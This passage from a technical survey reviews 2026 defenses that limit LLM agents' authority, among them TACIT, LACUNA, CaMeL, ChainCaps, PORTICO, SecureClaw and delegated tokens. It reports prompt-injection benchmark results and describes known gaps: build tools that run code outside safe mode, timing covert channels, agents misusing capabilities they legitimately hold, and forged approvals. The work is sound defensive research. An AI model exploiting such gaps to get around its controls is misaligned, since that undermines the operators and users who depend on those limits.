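The injection trials show little about the wrapper, because the models mostly resisted the injections without it. MiniMax's three leaks all came in unwrapped runs, but that would happen about one time in eight even if the wrapper had no effect. Most of the measured benefit comes from the malicious requests, where MiniMax's leaks fell from eight to none. That drop is too large to put down to chance, but 11 requests cover few of the ways someone might ask.

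The suite also measures exactly what the types forbid, which is a secret reaching the agent's output. It is a good test of whether the compiler and library prevent such leaks, but it gives almost no evidence about attacks that delete a file or send a harmful message. The main reason to expect zero leaks from other models is the typing rule, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The agents could still do ordinary tasks with the wrapper in place. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artifact, since Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

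The paper also compares agents writing Scala with agents making ordinary tool calls on two standard benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software bugs.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
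| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The τ²-bench figures average ten runs of each task. Odersky and colleagues credit the small gains to the compiler's error messages and to results returned as typed objects. On SWE-bench Lite, the difference is five bugs. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 8% of snippets failed to compile and needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain.

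### LACUNA, where scope is the permission set

In TACIT, the agent's code requests a capability from the library. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let the surrounding program decide. A programmer writes a call to the model at the point where the program needs a result:

```
def summarize(folder: Folder^): String =
    val limit = 40
    agent[String]("Summarize the newest messages")
```

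When the program reaches the last line, the model writes Scala code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks it as if the programmer had typed it there. The code can use `folder`, `limit` and whatever the file defines or imports at its top level. The compiler rejects the code if it mentions `network` and no such name is in scope. The code must also return text, so it cannot return a function that keeps a reference to the folder.

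The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. It writes a correct subtraction, followed by a line that returns text instead of the number. Python would run the subtraction before detecting the mistake, but LACUNA runs neither line, so the balance stays at 100.

The scope works like the table of references that a caller gives to E's loader, except that nobody has to write the table. This makes mistakes easy, because a powerful object left in a nearby variable becomes part of the agent's permissions. A programmer can avoid this by putting the call in a small function whose parameters are the only things the model should have. The scope fully limits the agent only when capture checking and safe mode are on. Otherwise, the model's code can use reflection or start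 another program without holding any capability.

Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 400 tests, each combining a host program with a correct or faulty snippet, and the compiler handled all of them as intended. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions, the best of three small models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the snippets. They did not run a tool-calling agent on BrowseComp-Plus for comparison.

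LACUNA's results on τ²-bench are less encouraging than TACIT's. With the model deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks and ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. That 14-point gap is substantial, though the abstract describes the two as "on par", and in the retail domain the gap was 22 points. With gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the figures were 29.1% and 33.2%, and the compiler rejected 89% of that model's snippets in the telecom domain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Scala in training. TACIT's agents also wrote Scala, without a similar loss, so LACUNA's way of running a conversation may be part of the cause. The two studies used different models, and the LACUNA study ran each task only once.

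### CaMeL and the AgentDojo attacks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also has a model write a program, but it attaches labels to the data. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a small subset of Python, while a second model without tools reads untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and records in each value's label where the value came from. If the plan takes an account number from an email and passes it to a payment tool, a policy can block the payment based on the number's label. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike a reference, which gives its holder the power to do something, a label only restricts where a value may go. Odersky and colleagues, whose system competes with CaMeL, object that its Python subset has no user-defined functions and that labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. *Authority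 Is Not a String* (2026) adds that CaMeL's evaluation covers web and email agents, not coding agents.

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The percentages below are the share of user tasks each system completed.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
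| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Each row covers about 950 attacks. TACIT's one failure is arguably a scoring error. An attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a success for the attacker.

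TACIT did well largely because its version of the benchmark returns emails, web pages and reviews in the `Classified` wrapper, so the attacker's text rarely reaches the agent's model. The agent's instructions also mention side effects inside `map`, so this version may have enforced purity less strictly than the main suite.

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task success comparable to CaMeL's. This is fair for Gemini, except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL did very poorly. With o4-mini-high, however, CaMeL completed 81% of the workspace tasks and TACIT 53%. Neither comparison includes an undefended agent, so the table does not show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without a defense.

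Eight attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues connect them with a limit they acknowledge, that the compiler will not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability it legitimately holds.

### Model-written JavaScript at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs programs for other companies on its network, offers a similar design for JavaScript. Its Dynamic Workers feature, which entered open beta in March 2026 according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026), loads code that a model has just written into a fresh instance of the V8 engine:

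```
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
    compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
    mainModule: "agent.js",
    modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },
    env: { CHAT_ROOM: chatRoom },
    globalOutbound: null
});
```

The last line blocks the network, and the line above it lists the objects the code receives. This arrangement is similar to E's loader. When the model's code calls `env.CHAT_ROOM.post("Hello")`, the call goes back to the host, which carries it out and keeps any password for the chat service.

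Varda and colleagues recommend giving the code a purpose-built wrapper object rather than filtered web access. The usual argument for attenuation applies here: a wrapper contains only the operations its author chose to include, whereas a filter has to interpret every detail of every request to determine whether it is safe.

The developer decides how narrow the objects are. Cloudflare's *Codemode* describes a package that turns an agent's existing tools into methods. The package can include every tool from every connected MCP server, which gives the model's code the same pooled authority as an ordinary MCP client. In the documentation's example, the code can send email to any address.

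JavaScript also has no capture checking, so it does not stop code from passing text from an object that reads a mailbox to one that sends email. The similar system in *DADL* (2026), designed for companies' internal tools, has the same weakness. The paper concedes that an injected prompt may produce code that makes unexpected calls, and points out that once a single code-running tool replaces many separate ones, an application can no longer set permissions for each tool from outside. Cloudflare's package leaves out any tool that needs the user's approval, because it can't yet pause a running program to ask.

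Varda and colleagues report speed and token savings but no prompt-injection tests. They acknowledge that V8 has more security bugs than typical virtual-machine software, and describe further protections, including a second sandbox and security patches within hours.

A host could also run a model's code in a compartment of Hardened JavaScript, which the Endo project maintains. Passing objects would be simpler there, but an endless loop would block the host, whereas Cloudflare's package stops a program after 30 seconds by default.

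### What a successful compile leaves open

Scala's compiler cannot check an external program that the agent starts. TACIT limits the agent to a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues give `sbt`, a Scala build tool, as an example of a safe command. But `sbt` runs any code in a project's build file, so an agent that may edit that file and run `sbt` can execute code that never went through safe mode. This gap supports Odersky and colleagues' recommendation to run TACIT inside an ordinary sandbox where security is critical.

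Timing remains a covert channel, as it does in E. A pure function can run for a long time if the first letter of a password is A and finish at once otherwise. Each call might reveal only one bit, but the agent can make many calls. The later version of TACIT has an optional time limit, but its documentation says the limit is not a security boundary because a loop that only computes can keep running in the background.

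Type checking does not prevent an agent from misusing a capability it holds. If an agent has the capability to send money, code that pays the wrong account still compiles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer types could one day restrict values too, for example by requiring a number to stay below a limit. That would catch an excessive payment, but a wrong account number is harder to rule out because someone would have to specify the right accounts in advance.

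Safety depends on the trusted code being correct. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, few enough for a reviewer to read, but each new service needs its own wrapper. Scala lets a library's author mark code as safe when the compiler can't confirm it, and the author must then verify it by other means. A mistake in that check would have the same effect as the bad entries in E's list of approved Java methods.

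The compiler is still changing, and Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable". Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a further proof that safe mode provides the guarantees they rely on.

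## Narrowing and revoking authority at the tool interface

A Scala compiler can track a secret through a program, but most agents make one tool call at a time, and each result goes into the model's context, where no compiler can track it. Several designs from 2026 keep ordinary tool calls and put trusted software between the model and its tools.

### Budgets that travel with the data

Suppose an assistant can read company files, summarize text and send email to a list of outside partners. It reads a confidential salary spreadsheet and a public industry report, summarizes them together, and emails the summary to the partners. Each tool call is permitted, but salary data reaches people who should not have it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*.

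Narrower wrappers would not have prevented this. Both calls would still have succeeded if the file tool could open only that spreadsheet and the email tool could write only to those partners. A wrapper controls how an agent uses the object behind it, but not what happens to text the wrapper has already returned. Ben could receive other people's invoices in the mailbox example for the same reason.

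ChainCaps is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. It gives every value a budget, which is the set of destinations the value may still reach. A destination combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files under one folder. For each tool, the operator writes a manifest that sets the starting budget of any data the tool brings in and an upper limit on the budget of its output. When a tool turns the inputs x1 to xk into an output y, the proxy computes:

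```
budget(y) = limit(tool) ∩ budget(x1) ∩ ... ∩ budget(xk)
```

If the summarizing tool adds no limit of its own, the example works out as follows.

| Value | Show to the user | Save under /reports | Email to partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

The proxy blocks the email because the summary's budget does not include the partners. The assistant can still show the summary to the user.

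The proxy cannot trace which parts of the context influenced a sentence the model wrote, so it keeps one budget for the whole context. It narrows that budget with every value the model reads and applies it to whatever the model writes next. After the assistant reads the spreadsheet, it can't send the partners even an unrelated email unless a new session resets the budget or a signed, single-use token permits that message.

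Jiang and colleagues prove that if the proxy allows a call without such a token, every source that contributed to the call had the call's destination in its starting budget. The proof works because an intersection can remove destinations but never add one. Classical attenuation narrows references, whereas ChainCaps narrows data. A program with two references has the powers of both, but a value made from two others can go only where both could. CaMeL's labels also restrict data, but CaMeL needs its own interpreter, while ChainCaps works with unmodified agents and tool servers.

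Jiang and colleagues ran five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, three times each. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps and in 0% to 4.8% with it. They chose tasks that concentrate on this kind of failure, so the rates without ChainCaps do not indicate how often it happens in normal use. The attacks that still succeeded with ChainCaps involved injected instructions, scripts and shell commands. For example, if an agent writes a script and runs it later, the proxy may not detect where the script sends the data.

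### Grants that outlast their purpose

ChainCaps limits where data can go, but not how long an agent can keep using a tool. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines permissions that a coding agent needs for one step but can still use afterwards. It proposes PORTICO, which checks every tool call against a task contract. In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and then has to change a second file that depends on it.

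1. The contract gives the agent the first file and its tests. It also lists the second file as one the agent may request, and forbids access to some packaging notes.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO finds the matching rule and creates opaque handles for it, which appear in the model's next list of options.
3. The agent edits the file through a handle.
4. The tests pass, so PORTICO closes the grant and removes its handles from the list.
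5. If the model repeats an old handle, PORTICO refuses the call before it has any effect.

PORTICO ends or extends a grant only in response to a trusted event, such as the result of a test it launched itself or a command from an authenticated user. The model cannot trigger either change by writing that a step is finished.

A PORTICO handle works much like a caretaker, with a closing event that does the job of `gate.disable()`. Alice can disable her caretaker whenever she likes and later switch it back on, but a PORTICO contract sets most of the closing events in advance, and a closed grant stays closed. The agent then needs a new grant, based on a new trusted event. The timing problem of the distributed caretaker can also occur in PORTICO. If a grant closes while a call is in progress, the monitor has to check the handle again just before the call takes effect. The tested version avoids the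 problem by handling one request at a time.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the grant for it should have ended. PORTICO blocked every attempt, and the other version allowed every one. In six further cases with a live model, the agent was instructed to reuse an old handle to write a file, change Git data or contact the network. This succeeded in none of the six cases with PORTICO and in all six with the other version.

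These tests confirm that the switch works, but they don't measure how often a hijacked agent would try an old handle. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, even an agent with full access did nothing its contract forbade. In a set of tests with tempting but forbidden resources, PORTICO had no violations, while a fixed list of permitted tools had violations in 82% of runs. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so the score would not show whether a contract permitted the wrong file.

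### Opaque references in place of text

After PORTICO closes a grant, the text the agent has read stays in the model's context. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) is designed to keep sensitive text from entering the context at all.

1. A trusted gateway fetches the invoice, stores it, and gives the model the identifier `INV_42` and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date.
2. The model proposes sending `INV_42` to the approver.
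3. A policy engine checks the whole request and approves exactly this recipient, channel and version of the invoice.
4. A separate program, the executor, verifies the approval, replaces `INV_42` with the real invoice and sends it.

If a hijacked model changes the recipient after step 3, the executor rejects the call. An outsider who obtains the text `INV_42` learns nothing from it, because only trusted components can look it up. They do so only for the caller, session and destinations recorded with it, and only until it expires.

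Like a membrane, SecureClaw replaces what crosses a boundary and restores the original on the way back. But Miller's membrane passes data unchanged, whereas SecureClaw hides it from the model. `INV_42` is therefore more like a sealed box, which the model carries and the executor opens. SecureClaw also has no single switch that disables every identifier.

The summary is an exception, because the model has to read it to plan. Once text is in the context, the model can quote it, paraphrase it, save it to memory or send it to another agent. Deleting the invoice from the gateway's store doesn't remove those copies, and clearing the context doesn't remove any already saved or sent elsewhere. The gateway therefore has to decide what to release before the model reads it.

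Summaries keep up to eight items of a list and the first 512 characters of a text field, and replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders. To measure what the summaries reveal, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret. The summaries differed for 35 pairs, including all 12 whose secret was near the start of a free-text field. The gateway strips some suspicious markers, but an attacker's instructions written in ordinary prose near the start of such a field would probably also reach the model.

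The table compares SecureClaw with an undefended agent. Agent Security Bench, like AgentDojo, tests whether attackers can redirect an agent. AgentLeak checks final answers, messages between agents and shared memory for sensitive data.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Succeeded without a defense | Succeeded with SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 91.7% | 0% |
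| AgentLeak | 496 | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that attackers could redirect easily. All attacks also failed in runs with five model versions on Agent Security Bench. The test software automatically confirmed requests that the policy allowed, so the results don't include any protection from a user noticing a bad one.

In a smaller test, Ma and Schmid turned off one protection at a time. Secrets appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks when the identifiers were off, and in none when the executor's checks were off. The executor is still necessary because the identifiers do not stop a hijacked agent from sending something to the wrong person. It refused all 25 attempts to bypass it, most of which used forged, altered or reused approvals.

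All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions the policy allowed. In three, the action affected a person or account the attacker had chosen, and in the fourth it affected the wrong object. A more specific policy might have blocked them, but someone would have had to write it.

### Deriving a weaker token offline

In E, Alice can narrow a reference herself. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens, a program that wants a narrower token normally has to request it from an authorization server. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes letting the holder of a token derive a weaker one on its own. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

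Suppose a planning agent has a root token that lets it read two quarterly reports and search an index for an hour. It wants a helper to read one report. In simplified form, the two tokens are:

```
root:    read_file(path is Q3 or Q4), search_index(anything), 60 minutes
derived: read_file(path is Q3), 30 minutes
```

1. The planner leaves out the search tool and restricts the file tool to the third-quarter report.
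2. It sets an expiry time no later than the root token's.
3. It adds the helper's public key and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the root token.
4. It signs the new token with its own private key.

For each call, the helper presents both tokens and signs the tool name and arguments with its own key. A program in front of the tool, called the enforcement point, needs only the issuer's public key to check the chain offline. It verifies the root token's signature. For each later token, it confirms that the previous holder signed it, that the hash matches the parent, and that the token adds no tool, looser limit or later expiry. It then verifies the helper's signature and checks that the last token allows the call, so it would reject a request for the fourth-quarter report.

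The hash prevents someone from attaching the helper's token to a different grant that the planner holds for another task. The signature on each call fixes a weakness of bearer tokens, since a token copied from a model's context is useless without the private key. However, a hijacked model can still request any call the token permits, and the agent's own software will sign it.

Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. The draft also excludes the following threats:

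- a dishonest or compromised issuer
- an enforcement point that skips the checks
- a thief who has the agent's private key
- attacks that extract the model's weights, instructions or context

The draft defines no way to revoke an individual token. Bob's messages go through a caretaker that can be switched off, but the helper's calls go straight to the tool, so the planner cannot end the helper's access before the token expires. Niyikiza recommends short token lifetimes and suggests that a companion document could add revocation at the enforcement point. The enforcement point would then have to receive revocation notices, which would give up some of the benefit of working offline.

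Niyikiza's draft was still an individual proposal in June 2026, with no formal standing at the IETF. It reports no trials with agents, and formal verification of the rules for comparing limits was unfinished. In September, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) proposed a similar mechanism intended to converge with Niyikiza's.

### What child agents inherit

An agent can also delegate work by starting another agent on the same system. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that treats agents as processes, which can start children, load new skills and write their own tools. A new tool gives the agent no new authority over existing resources, because the runtime checks the agent's grants again when the tool tries to use a file or service.

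A parent can pass a grant to a child unchanged or narrowed, but never widened. The host can also set a ceiling for the task, and each descendant gets the same ceiling or a lower one. An action must fall within both the grant and the ceiling. For example, if a parent may write anywhere in a project but the task's ceiling covers only the documentation folder, a child that receives the parent's full grant can write only in that folder.

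An agent cannot regain revoked access by restoring an earlier saved state, because the runtime applies later revocations to that state. Messages between agents also keep the sensitivity labels of the data in them, so a parent cannot remove the restrictions on a secret by passing it through a child.

The ceiling applies to an agent's descendants, so by itself it would not stop the inbox-summarizing agent described earlier from asking an independent finance agent that has its own credential to pay a bill.

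When a parent gives a child a spending limit, that amount must also be subtracted from the parent's own limit, because sharing money, unlike sharing a file, uses it up. Otherwise, a parent with a $10 limit could give each of three children a $10 limit, and the children could spend $30. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that does this subtraction. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so a parent could raise its own limit by giving a child one. The next version fixed this.

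In Zhang's main tests, all 33 tasks succeeded safely, with no unauthorized effects or wrongful refusals. Runs with a real model included 12 longer workflows, which also all succeeded safely. Zhang presents these figures as a description of one configuration, not as rates to expect elsewhere. They are best read as evidence that the runtime follows its own rules in the cases tested.

### Blocked work and the cost of policies

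These controls also stop some legitimate work. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. The tasks differ between rows, so the table does not rank the systems. It compares PORTICO with a fixed list of permitted tools, and the other systems with an undefended agent.

| System | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| PORTICO | 97% | 87% |
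| SecureClaw, on AgentDojo | 70% | 61% |

When PORTICO could not grant extra access during a task, its completion rate fell to 21%. In a further 42 tests on real projects, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never revoked anything completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early, and some left the agent no way to request it again. Santos-Grueiro argues that a visible failure is better than hidden excess authority, which is reasonable where a mistake would be serious. But people who keep running into refusals may write broader contracts. Niyikiza similarly warns that setting the delegation limit too low encourages agents to share broad tokens directly.

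Policy quality made an even larger difference to ChainCaps. With expert manifests, it blocked every attack in one test and let agents complete every ordinary task. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks, and agents again completed every ordinary task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and agents completed only half the ordinary tasks. The two lower blocking rates match 10/11 and 3/11, which suggests a small set of attacks, but the gap between them is still large.

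Reusing policies should reduce the effort of writing them. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 test episodes and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures held back for checking. Nobody measured how long the contracts took to write or review. A careful policy is probably worth the effort for an agent that handles the same kind of invoice every day, but for a single coding task, writing the contract could take longer than checking the agent's changes by hand.

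SecureClaw's policy also has to identify which fields are sensitive. Ma and Schmid found that leaks increased when the policy missed some sensitive fields, while marking too many fields had little downside in the range they tested. Operators should therefore mark a field as sensitive if they are unsure.

### Classical patterns and the missing membrane

| System | What the agent uses | Who narrows it | What ends access | Closest classical pattern |
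|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | Ordinary tools, with a budget on each value | The proxy, following the operator's manifests | No separate off switch | Attenuation, applied to data |
| PORTICO | An opaque handle for one resource and action | The contract's author | A trusted event | Caretaker |
| SecureClaw | An identifier for hidden text | The gateway and policy engine | Expiry | Sealed box |
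| Attenuating tokens | A signed token tied to a private key | Any holder allowed to delegate | Expiry | A weaker wrapper passed to someone else |
| Agent libOS | A grant held by the runtime | The parent or the host | Revocation, expiry or a use limit | Endowment of a new object by its creator |

None of the five reproduces a full membrane. Suppose an agent uses a temporary grant to create a sharing link for a folder. PORTICO can close the grant, but the link keeps working. To prevent this, the trusted software would have to give the model a handle instead of the link, and disable that handle when the grant closed. SecureClaw replaces sensitive values with identifiers and PORTICO can close grants, but neither does both for everything a tool returns.

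None of them provides a powerbox either. They rely on rules written in advance rather than on what the user picks, and some also ask the user to approve requests the agent has already made. These approvals risk bringing back the confirmation dialogs that people learn to click through.
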